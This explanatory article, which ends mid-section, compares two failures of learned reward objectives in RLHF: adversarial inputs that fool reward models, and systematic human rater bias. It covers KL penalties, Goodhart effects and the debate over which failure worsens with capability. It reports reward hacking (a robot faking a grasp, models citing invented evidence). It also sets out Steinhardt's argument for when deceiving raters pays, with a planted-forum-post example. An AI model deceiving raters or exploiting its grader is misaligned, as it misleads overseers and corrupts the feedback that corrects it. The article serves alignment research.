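# Which failure of learned objectives worsens as AI models grow more capable

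## What is a learned objective, and in which two ways can it fail?

A learned objective is a scoring function that developers obtain by training a model on data instead of writing the rules by hand. They use one when they can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot easily specify it. The most common kind is a reward model, a neural network that predicts, as a single number, how much people would like a given answer to a prompt. Another kind is a model judge, a language model that developers prompt or train to grade the outputs of other models. Developers then train an AI model to produce outputs that score highly, which can include outputs that score highly only because of a flaw in the scoring.

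A learned objective can fail in two ways. It may give a high score to an output that the people it imitates would plainly reject. Such an output is called an adversarial input. Or it may imitate people accurately, including their mistakes, so that an output scores well because people misjudge it. A regular error in human judgment is called a systematic bias. Researchers disagree about which failure becomes the bigger problem as AI models grow more capable.

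### How people's choices become a training score

The standard way to train on a learned objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularised its current form, using simulated robots and Atari games. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring function for the backflip by hand, and it produced a clumsier flip.

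For language models, the process starts with a model that has learned to predict text and has then been trained on examples of good answers. This starting model is the reference policy. "Policy" is the usual word for the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example of the steps that follow. The researchers wanted a model that writes good short summaries of Reddit posts.

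The team first hired labelers to read a post and two summaries of it and choose the better summary, and it released a dataset of 64,832 such choices. Even careful people disagree on this task. Labelers made the same choice as the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

Next they fitted the reward model. They took a language model, added a layer that outputs a single number r, and trained it to predict the labelers' choices. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores:

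P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two summaries have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring summary's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two ratings to predict who wins. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice, averaged over the dataset. A confident wrong prediction adds a lot to the loss, so training adjusts the scores to fit the choices as well as possible.

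Then they trained the policy. It writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. No person reads the summaries during this step, so it can run for as long as the developers like, but a flaw in the reward model can also go unseen for a while.

The last ingredient is a limit on drift. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives output y to some prompt, and π₀(y) for the reference policy's probability. Then

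KL = the sum over all outputs y of π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt in one of two ways with equal probability, and training shifts the split to 90–10. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. If training makes the policy always give an answer that the reference policy gave once in a hundred tries, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Best-of-n is a method that draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives its divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for a thousand draws and 10 nats for sixty thousand.

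A KL penalty subtracts some multiple of this divergence from the reward. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering and keeps its outputs close to the kind the reward model saw in training, where its scores are meaningful. Most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook that its author keeps up to date. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so the score need not be learned.

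### Three rewards, two gaps

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three notions of a good output in the pipeline. The oracle reward is what the developers truly want, such as a correct answer. Determining it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at scale. The human reward is what individual raters approve when they have a few minutes for each output and take the usual shortcuts. The training reward is the automatic score that stands in for the raters during policy training, typically the output of a reward model. Much of the literature calls the training reward the proxy reward, and uses "gold reward" for whatever score represents the true goal.

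If all three are on the same scale, the total error in the training reward splits into two parts:

training − oracle = (training − human) + (human − oracle)

The first bracket is the reward model's error in matching its raters, and a large positive value marks an adversarial input. The second bracket is the raters' error in matching the truth, which includes their systematic bias. The two errors can add up or partly cancel. They partly cancel, for example, when raters slightly overrate long answers and a particular reward model scores those answers lower than the raters would.

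Gao and colleagues make the same distinction. They measured over-optimization, which is training past the point where the gold reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, and traced it to the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it learns from. They listed as their main limitation that their set-up left out a second source, the mismatch between the labels and what people intend. Much of the experimental work on the subject has this limitation, because using a second model in place of human raters is much cheaper.

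### Show the output to the raters

A two-step test separates the two failures. First, people like those who made the comparisons judge an output with a high training reward, under the same conditions as the original raters. If they reject it, the reward model was wrong. If they approve it but people with more knowledge or more time reject it, the raters were wrong and the reward model accurately reproduced their judgment. The test develops a remark by Wen and colleagues that exploiting only the training reward does less harm, because people who recognise a bad output can refuse it.

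Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an early reward model, using weaker and weaker KL penalties to allow more optimization, and asked labelers to compare the results with summaries written by people. With light optimization, the labelers liked the summaries better than before. With more, their approval fell while the predicted approval stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. One policy, at a KL divergence of 250, summarised a post about taking up gymnastics with a line that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its other summaries repeated much of the same odd wording whatever the post was about. These summaries still conveyed the rough gist, but they were adversarial inputs to the reward model, which scored them highly even though no labeler would mistake them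 for good writing.

Now take one prompt, "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?", and three bad answers that all score well.

The first answer repeats a string of rare tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) for a paragraph. Lambert gives this as an example of what a policy can find when training has left numerical quirks in the reward model. Raters reject the answer at a glance, so the error is in the reward model.

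The second answer stretches one sentence about the heart, muscles and stress into four lines that add almost nothing. The test gives a mixed result here because people have some bias toward length and reward models tend to have more. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved summaries, then checked how often other people and reward models preferred the edited version. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time and the largest reward model in this test only 62.6%. If the edits were real improvements, we can attribute people's misses to human judgment and the reward model's additional misses, about 14 percentage points, to the model itself.

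Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found the same pattern across several features of style. They rewrote answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and asked three people to judge each pair. The learned objective's preference differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. On average, the presence of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with the human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Jargon shows how this can happen. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers used jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models turned this slight preference into a strong one. People liked lists, however, nearly as much as the reward models did. So "style bias" is not a single failure, and each feature needs its own comparison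 with human raters.

The third answer is fluent and confident, and it supports an exaggerated claim with a clinical trial that never took place. A rater with three minutes will probably approve it, although someone who looks up the trial will not. This is systematic bias, and it occurs in practice. Wen and colleagues saw models defend wrong answers with invented evidence after RLHF. Still, the classification depends on the raters' working conditions. If the same raters had half an hour and a search engine, they would reject the answer, and a reward model that still scored it highly would itself be at fault.

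The test also needs a majority of several raters, because careful people agree only about three times in four and one rater's rejection proves little. Its second half requires someone better informed, and on hard tasks there may be nobody. If even the experts are fooled, the test can't distinguish a systematic bias from a good answer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model.

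### The hand that seemed to grasp

An early real case of systematic bias comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the work of Christiano and colleagues. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and raters judged it from video. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. This is systematic bias by the test above, because the raters approved and anyone with a second camera angle would not have. The reward model had predicted its raters correctly. The raters were misled by the lack of depth information in the flat picture, not by carelessness, which is why Casper and colleagues file the case under partial observability. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

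The 2017 paper also contains a failure of the other kind. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for the game Pong only on comparisons from the start of training, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the goal and had no data on the kind of play the policy later developed. The fix was to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changed. More comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed the robot hand's failure, because every new rater would have seen the same misleading picture.

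### What "more capable" and "worsens" can mean

Whether a failure worsens with capability depends on what "worsens" and "capability" mean. A more capable policy may be a larger model, or a model of any size that has been optimized more, through longer training, a weaker KL penalty or a larger n in best-of-n. KL divergence is the usual measure of the amount of optimization, but Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods, since reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n does for a similar gain in score.

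A third meaning is a better grasp of how the grading works. A policy with this ability could produce outputs that target the grader's specific weaknesses, whereas ordinary training finds them by chance. Gao and colleagues call this adversarial Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They thought their own models were too weak to do this, and expected that their results might no longer hold once models became strong enough.

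In practice all of these tend to rise together, and the grader often improves too. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, made the policy and the reward model the same size. An experiment that enlarges the policy while holding the reward model fixed tests only part of what changes when a developer moves to its next generation of models.

"Worsens" can also mean several things. A failure can become more frequent, the gap between the training reward and the oracle reward can widen, or the bad outputs can do more harm or become harder to notice. Wen and colleagues measure the last of these with the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right. These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, an older model might give 40 wrong answers in every 100, of which raters accept half, while a newer one gives 20, of which raters accept 80%. The number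 of errors raters miss then falls from 20 to 16, even though each remaining error is much harder to catch.

The last sense also skews the comparison toward systematic bias, regardless of the evidence. An adversarial input is by definition one that raters would reject if they saw it, so the test counts any output subtle enough to get past them as systematic bias. A finding that errors are getting harder for raters to notice will therefore always count toward systematic bias, and a fair comparison must also consider frequency, the size of the gap and harm. Adversarial inputs can still go unnoticed when nobody reads the outputs.

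## What are the two views, and who argues for them?

Some researchers expect adversarial inputs to become the bigger problem, because a stronger policy finds more of the errors in a learned objective. Others expect routine human feedback to keep adversarial inputs under control, and worry more about outputs that fool the people giving it. Much of this argument took place in online essays and their comments, mainly in 2022 and 2023.

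### Training as an attack on the grader

Gleave (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, makes a detailed case that adversarial inputs will remain a serious problem. The essay comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every machine learning system that does a non-trivial task has weaknesses that a moderately resourced attacker can exploit.
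2. A reward model is such a system. Training rewards the policy for raising the reward model's score, so it also rewards the policy for exploiting those weaknesses.
3. People can correct the reward model, but the policy may find new exploits faster than they can correct them.

The conclusion is that training will tend to produce a policy that exploits its grader instead of doing the task.

The evidence for the first premise comes largely from image classifiers, which researchers had spent nearly a decade trying to protect. One measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of images that a classifier provably labels correctly however an attacker alters the pixels, up to a set limit. For very small alterations, a leading method reached 77.8% on a standard set of photographs, while the best ordinary classifier got 91.0% of unaltered photographs right. When the limit was three times as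 large, certified accuracy fell to 54.6%, even though people still can't see alterations of that size. Defences that look strong can also fail quickly. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes a defence from a top computer security conference that had 92% accuracy on clean images. Changing one character in the attack's code cut this to 5%.

Gleave doubts that these weaknesses will disappear once a system is good enough at its task, partly because his team found a way to beat a Go program that plays better than any human. He also cites evidence that methods for resisting attack reduce ordinary accuracy somewhat. If so, the most capable system at any given time could be unusually easy to exploit. But he grants that capability often helps. For example, training an image classifier on more data beforehand makes it harder to attack.

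The second premise requires only that the policy be directly rewarded for raising the score, even if the policy is neither clever nor malicious. Gleave therefore rates the risk of exploitation as high for a reward model and only low to medium for a tool that developers use to audit a finished model. The audited model gets no direct reward for fooling the tool, although there is some pressure to fool it if developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes.

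These premises explain why the problem would persist, but it would worsen only if attacks improved faster than defences. Gleave treats whether they do as an open empirical question and proposes measuring how quickly robustness, meaning resistance to attack, improves with scale. The gap widens if robustness improves more slowly than capability and stays constant if both improve at the same rate. He thought a constant balance between attack and defence was a natural default assumption. His subjective estimates were a 20% chance that researchers solve robustness before AI transforms the world, 45% that they solve it afterwards and 35% that they never do. "Solve" here means only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe.

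### Why a wider search finds bigger errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave an older reason to expect worsening, which he called "Goodhart's Curse". *Goodhart's Curse* explains it with a choice among ten actions. Five are truly worth $10 each, and our estimates of their value are accurate (the errors have a standard deviation of $2). The other five are truly worth −$20 each, and our estimates of them are very poor (a standard deviation of $100). None of the estimates is biased. But if we pick the action with the highest estimate, we will pick a bad one about nine times in ten, because the highest estimate among the bad actions averages about $96, compared with about $12 among the good ones. Picking the highest estimate favours actions whose value we have overestimated, and so favours the actions we understand least.

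The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose all the options are equally good and the errors in our estimates follow a bell curve. On average, the highest estimate is then about 1.5 standard deviations too high with ten options, 3.2 with a thousand, and 4.9 with a million. A more capable AI in effect searches more options, so Yudkowsky expects it to find smaller loopholes and exploit them further. Training by small steps is also a search, though it never lists the options.

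The result can still improve as the overestimate grows. Suppose the proxy reward and the gold reward both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. Then the best of a thousand options by proxy reward has a gold reward about 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 2.4. The output improves even though the gap between the two rewards widens. Yudkowsky raises a case like this and admits that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) later supplied part of the answer by proving that the outcome depends critically on how common very large errors are. If the distribution of errors has a long tail, further optimization can become useless for the true goal or even damage it.

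Yudkowsky's argument also partly supports those who worry more about human error. *Goodhart's Curse* distinguishes the AI's current estimate of its target, the target as its designers defined it, and what people truly value. As the AI learns more, the errors in its estimate of the defined target shrink. Any difference between the defined target and people's true values remains, and the AI keeps searching for places where that difference is large. If the defined target is "whatever the raters would approve", the shrinking errors correspond to adversarial inputs and the remaining ones to the raters' own mistakes. The match with RLHF is loose, because a more capable policy does not by itself improve the reward model, which needs someone to collect new comparisons.

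Alex Turner, writing in 2022 with Garrett Baker, agreed that no grader is likely to withstand a powerful search, and concluded that developers should avoid building AIs that carry out such a search. He imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise a boy who cares only about how she would rate his behaviour, or one who cares about working hard. At first they act alike. As the first boy gets cleverer, he looks for anything that raises the rating, including her crush on the gym teacher, and eventually finds tricks that earn top ratings without any schoolwork. The second boy has no reason to look for such tricks, because they wouldn't help him work hard. Turner argued that a person can have imperfect values without looking for ways to exploit the flaws in them.

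This weakens the idea that every capable AI will deliberately search for flaws in its own objective. It weakens Gleave's argument less, because Turner was discussing how a trained AI makes decisions and explicitly set aside the use of a grader during training. In RLHF, the training algorithm reinforces a high-scoring exploit whatever the policy's goals are. To get an AI that wants to make diamonds, Turner proposes rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds. That reward must be accurate enough, at least early on, for the AI to learn to want diamonds and not something else that earns the reward.

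### Why feedback might be enough

In the comments under Gleave's essay, one reader argued that RLHF does not need a reward model that can withstand every attack. It needs people whom the AI cannot fool, which is a different problem. Together with Steinhardt's argument about deception, described below, the comments support this line of reasoning:

1. A reward model needs to be accurate only on the kinds of output that the current policy produces.
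2. If the policy finds an adversarial input, people will see it when they next compare outputs. They will reject it, and the updated reward model will stop rewarding it.
3. People do not correct an error that they make themselves, so further comparisons teach the reward model to repeat it.
4. A more capable policy is better at producing outputs that exploit people's errors.

The conclusion is that adversarial inputs will stay manageable while the exploitation of human misjudgment grows.

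On this account, a fragile reward model mainly lowers sample efficiency, meaning developers need more human comparisons to improve the policy by the same amount. The commenter had the impression that larger models need fewer comparisons, and he saw no particular reason for that trend to reverse. The KL penalty also helps by limiting how far the policy can move before people check its outputs again.

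He also ranked the failures by harm. Even an unsophisticated policy can stumble on a flaw in a reward model, so he expected such flaws to appear early, when developers have a strong commercial reason to fix them. Until then, the flaws make the product less useful, but he didn't see how they would lead to disaster. A policy that fools its overseers, however, could keep doing so unnoticed. His argument depends on people recognising the exploits when they see them, and Gleave had already warned that manual inspection could miss an exploit that is subtle or rare.

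Gleave agreed that in ordinary RLHF, with regular new comparisons, the problem is one of sample efficiency. At worst the policy would move from one exploit to the next, which he called "useless, but probably not that dangerous". But he thought the number of comparisons needed could be enormous. It might grow in proportion to the difficulty of the task if correcting one exploit teaches the reward model to recognise many similar ones, or exponentially if people have to correct most exploits separately. He did not see why the occasional corrections in RLHF would work better than deliberate training against attacks, which had made models harder to exploit but left them vulnerable.

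Gleave expected the cost to rise most when developers want a model to do something new. Early RLHF mostly brought out abilities that a model had already acquired from human text, and a small amount of feedback was enough. He argued that a model would need far more reinforcement learning to go well beyond the best humans, and that people could not supply fresh comparisons fast enough. Developers would then rely on the reward model for longer, and the policy would exploit it. The commenter replied that developers could keep collecting comparisons during training. He also suspected that a model would have to be smarter than people to predict their writing, in which case bringing out existing abilities might be enough for superhuman performance. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* later gave some support to Gleave's concern. It notes a growing focus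 on large-scale reinforcement learning and predicts that this will make reward hacking worse, but the prediction covers all kinds of reward, including scores from programs that check answers.

Gleave also worried that a temporary mistake in the reward could have lasting effects. If training rewards a harmful act before anyone notices the error, the model may develop a tendency toward such acts. When developers start to penalise them, training might remove the tendency or might teach the model to hide it. If the model learns to hide it, an adversarial input could lead to deception even after people have corrected the reward model. The commenter doubted that brief training on a changing series of exploits would much affect the model's general behaviour. Gleave later said that he could see it going either way and that his case did not depend on it. Neither offered an experiment that settles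 the point.

They also disagreed about direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The commenter thought DPO should solve the problem if fragile reward models were the cause. Gleave suspected the problem would remain in a less visible form, because DPO is derived from the same objective as RLHF with a KL penalty.

### When does deception start to pay?

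In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, Steinhardt (2023) argues that more capable models will fool people more often. He defines deception as fooling or manipulating the supervisor instead of doing the task, because this earns an equal or better reward. The definition doesn't require the model to intend to deceive.

Suppose people rate outputs from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if nobody notices, and a deceptive answer that someone catches gets 1. If deception succeeds with probability p, it earns more on average than honesty when

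6.5p + 1 × (1 − p) > 6

or when p is greater than 5/5.5, about 91%. A policy that could fool its raters 85% of the time would do better to answer honestly, so training would discourage deception. A policy that could fool them 95% of the time would do better to deceive. Steinhardt concludes that serious deception might be almost absent until models are already very good at it, and then spread quickly. The change would be more gradual in practice, because some questions make deception easier than others.

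The numbers are only an illustration. If the task is so hard that the policy's best honest answer would get a 4, deception scores higher on average once it succeeds more than 55% of the time. If an honest answer would get a 6.5, deception never scores higher on average, however skilled the policy is. Greater capability makes deception more likely to succeed, but it also improves the honest answers that deception has to outscore. The danger is greatest on tasks that the policy can't yet do well and that people can't easily check.

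Adversarial inputs have no such threshold. If a string of nonsense happens to get a high score, both weak and strong policies benefit from producing it. This difference fits the commenter's expectation that flaws in reward models show up early. It also means that a low rate of deception in today's models is weak evidence about later ones.

Steinhardt also points out a drawback of collecting more feedback. The text models learn from before RLHF contains plenty of politeness and flattery but relatively little about how to deceive a particular person. With few human ratings, a model tends toward truth or mild deception, but more ratings can teach it about the raters' blind spots. So the fresh comparisons that correct adversarial inputs could also help a policy learn which errors people miss. Longer conversations would let it adapt to one person's beliefs, and internet access would let it change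 the evidence. Steinhardt imagines a model that posts a false answer on a web forum from a fake account and then cites the post as a source.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make the same general prediction in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They argue that if developers train human-level or better AI the way they train current models, it could learn to act deceptively because that earns more reward.

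### Where the views agree and what they predict

Gleave and the commenter both accept that a policy will exploit a fixed reward model with enough training against it. The commenter considered that case probably hopeless without a very strong limit on how far the policy can drift. They disagree about whether people can supply corrections quickly enough, which depends on the task and the budget. They also judge which problem is worse differently. Gleave emphasises how often exploitation will happen and how much it will cost to correct, while the commenter emphasises how much harm each failure can do. Adversarial inputs could become more common while systematic bias becomes more dangerous.

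Reward hacking can have more than one cause. Steinhardt put the chance that both deception and stronger optimization will lead to reward hacking in future models above 50%. Gleave found it plausible both that people would reward the wrong thing and that reward models would mispredict people, and saw no reason to consider the first much more likely. He also extends his argument to human graders, suggesting that people may have adversarial inputs too, which are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive. He gives the extreme manipulation of cult members as an example of human vulnerability.

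The two views are closest on tasks that people cannot judge at all. Developers would need AI systems to help grade these tasks, and people could no longer recognise and correct those systems' mistakes. The commenter's reassurance that people will reject an exploit when they see it would then no longer hold. Gleave thought one remedy might be to train the grader to answer "I don't know" on strange inputs, which is probably easier than grading them all correctly, though still hard.

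The predictions in the table are inferred from the arguments above and assume the stronger form of each view. Each row changes one thing and holds the rest constant. In the audit, ordinary raters and then experts apply the two-step test described earlier.

| What changes | If adversarial inputs are the growing problem | If systematic bias is the growing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Larger policy | It finds more outputs that score well and that raters would reject. | It produces more wrong outputs that raters accept. |
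| Better reward model | Exploits become harder to find, but a strong policy still finds them. | Scores match raters more closely, and the raters' own errors remain. |
| Longer training run | Raters' approval eventually falls while the score rises, even with fresh comparisons. | With fresh comparisons, raters' approval holds up or rises while correctness stalls or falls. |
| Human audit | Ordinary raters reject many of the outputs. | Ordinary raters approve most of the outputs, and experts reject many of those. |

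## Why does training seldom reach nonsense outputs?

The argument that human feedback can keep adversarial inputs under control relies partly on the KL penalty, which limits how far a policy can drift before people look at its outputs again. The penalty makes some outputs almost unreachable. A string of random tokens is so improbable under the reference policy that no realistic score would offset the penalty, whereas a well-written falsehood may need very little drift. The training algorithm is a second barrier, because it can directly reinforce an output only after the policy has produced it. This barrier matters more now that many developers train without a KL penalty.

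### What an unlikely output costs

With a KL penalty, training maximises

average reward − b × KL

where b is the weight of the penalty. For a given prompt, the best possible policy is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / b) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for output y and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is therefore proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward / b). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as tilting the reference policy toward high-reward outputs.

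To see why this policy is the best one, rearrange the formula to get r(y) = b × ln(π\*(y) / π₀(y)) + b × ln Z. If we put this in place of the reward, the terms in π₀ cancel, and the objective for any policy π becomes

b × ln Z − b × (the KL divergence of π from π\*)

The first part is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second part is never negative and equals zero only when π and π\* are the same, so no policy can do better than π\*.

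Now compare two outputs, A and B. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

ln(π\*(A) / π\*(B)) = ln(π₀(A) / π₀(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / b

If A starts out g nats less likely than B, it has to score b × g more points than B to draw level.

If b = 0.1, a nonsense string that is 1,300 nats less likely than a good answer, which is close to a measured case described below, would need a reward 130 points higher. A lead of just 3 points already corresponds to a prediction that people will prefer an answer 95% of the time. A persuasive falsehood might be only 5 nats less likely than the honest answer, or about 150 times rarer. It would need a lead of only 0.5 points, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 62%. A weaker penalty lowers both required leads in proportion, but even at b = 0.01 the nonsense string would need a lead of 13 points.

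These figures are for single outputs. A policy can word the same falsehood in many ways and can write many different nonsense strings, so the figure for a whole category depends on the total probability of its high-scoring outputs.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that developers usually give the reward model's score at the end of an output but spread the penalty over its tokens. At b = 0.1, making a one-in-10,000 token nearly certain adds a penalty of about 0.9 points. A policy can still gain from one such token if it raises the score by more than that, but a hundred of them would add about 92 points.

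### How much reward a given drift can buy

The same algebra limits how far the average reward can rise. Since a KL divergence is never negative, every policy satisfies

average reward ≤ b × KL + b × ln Z

This holds for any positive b, whether or not the developers use that weight. Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's outputs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Z is the average of exp(r / b) over those outputs, which for a bell curve equals exp(μ/b + σ²/(2b²)). Substituting this and writing K for the KL divergence gives

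rise in average reward ≤ bK + σ²/(2b)

The right-hand side is smallest when b = σ/√(2K), and then

rise in average reward ≤ σ√(2K)

A budget of 2 nats therefore allows a rise of at most 2 standard deviations, 8 nats allows 4, and 32 nats allows 8. Doubling the gain takes four times the drift. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the bound holds for any training algorithm whenever extreme rewards are about as rare as on a bell curve, or rarer.

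The bound also applies to errors in the reward. If the difference between an output's score and its true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a drift of 8 nats can raise the average error by at most 2 points. This holds whether the error came from the reward model or from the raters.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added a limit that depends on the amount of human feedback. In their model, a policy trained on M comparisons can raise the gold reward by at most

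σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons can support about 6.4 nats of useful drift, and three million can support about 8.7. Further drift may still raise the proxy reward, but the limit on the gold reward stays where it is.

To test the formula, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. Their scaling law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. It implies that each additional nat of useful drift requires nearly three times as many comparisons, which resembles the exponential growth that Gleave feared. However, the mathematical model assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, so comparing two responses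 gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise from one response to others, so they may need fewer comparisons than the theory suggests.

### When extreme scores are common

The square-root bound fails if extreme rewards are too common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes this case, with the proxy reward written as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error.

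A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance that a value X drawn from it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In symbols, e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. Financial returns are a familiar example, whereas a bell curve is light-tailed.

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any budget ε above zero, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. On rare occasions, this policy produces outputs with enormous proxy rewards, and otherwise it behaves like the reference policy. If the true value V is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its average. The average proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the outputs are, on average, no better than those of the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic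 Goodhart".

How far a policy must drift to produce huge errors depends heavily on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose a policy produces outputs with errors above 1,000 points once in every thousand tries, which raises the average error by about 1 point or more. If the starting probability of an error above x is 1/x³, such outputs begin at one in a billion, and the drift is about 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), or 0.014 nats. If errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the starting probability is about e^(−500,000), and the same policy requires a drift of about 500 nats.

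The light-tailed case is more reassuring. A limit on KL divergence limits the average reward, and any gain shrinks to zero as the KL budget does. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then the average true value rises without limit as b approaches zero, which means that over-optimization would never occur under those conditions.

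Over-optimization still occurs in experiments, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the reward model's errors depend on quality. This can happen even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve, and the reward model makes large errors on outputs within one standard deviation of the average but none on the rest. If we accept only outputs with very high scores, nearly all of them will be mediocre outputs that the reward model overrated. However high we set the cutoff, their average true quality stays within one standard deviation of the overall average.

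### The price of one nonsense string

To find out whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues examined two. They used the larger, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify.

Random samples rarely include the most extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings directly. They repeatedly replaced tokens in a 133-token string to raise its Starling score. The best string scored 2.2377, while the chat model's own texts averaged −0.3329. The chat model assigned this string a log-probability of −1339.70, or about −10 per token.

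Imagine a policy that writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the chat model. Its average reward rises by

0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) ≈ 0.026 points

and its KL divergence is about

0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats

(The formulas printed in the paper have sign slips, but its results agree with these.)

A policy could raise its score far more with the same 13.35 nats of divergence. Best-of-n reaches that divergence at about 1.7 million samples. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of that many samples is on average almost five standard deviations above the mean, close to the square-root bound of 5.2. With b = 0.1, writing the string every time would incur a penalty of 134 points for a gain of about 2.6.

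Starling may still have better exploits, because the search was brief and covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. Kwa and colleagues accept that a stronger method might find heavy tails in this or other reward models. But even on strong reward models, nonsense can outscore good answers and still be so improbable that its higher score doesn't outweigh the drift from the reference policy needed to produce it. Changing the calculation at b = 0.1 would require either scores more than a hundred points higher or strings that are far more likely under the reference policy.

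### Training can only reinforce what the policy writes

The formula for π\* describes the best policy, but training still has to find it. The grader scores only what the policy writes, so an exploit the policy never writes earns no reward, however high it would have scored.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that several later projects have built on, draws 16 outputs for each of 512 prompts at every step, or 8,192 in all. Ten thousand such steps would produce about 82 million outputs. If the policy stayed the same throughout, an output with a log-probability of −18 would probably appear about once. The Starling string, with a probability of about 1 in 10^582 under the chat model, would never appear. But a persuasive trick that the policy used once in 150 tries would appear about 55 times in the first step alone.

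Each update changes which outputs the policy is likely to produce next, so training can gradually reach a very unlikely output if the intermediate outputs also earn higher rewards. Stiennon and colleagues' policy probably reached its odd summaries this way, ending 250 nats from where it started. An isolated string that scores well only when nearly every token is right has no such intermediate outputs. The sampling barrier is therefore strong against isolated nonsense but much weaker against a bad habit whose reward rises with each small step.

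Many algorithms also slow change through clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 has no incentive to rise above 0.012. The limit applies to change from a recent version of the policy, not from the reference policy, so a token with a probability of 0.0001 could still reach 0.5 in about 47 steps of 20%. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28% because the usual limit kept the policy from exploring unlikely tokens.

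### How better language models change the costs

Both barriers depend on how likely the reference policy is to produce an output, and that likelihood changes as language models improve. The argument here is an inference from the formula using made-up figures, not an experimental finding.

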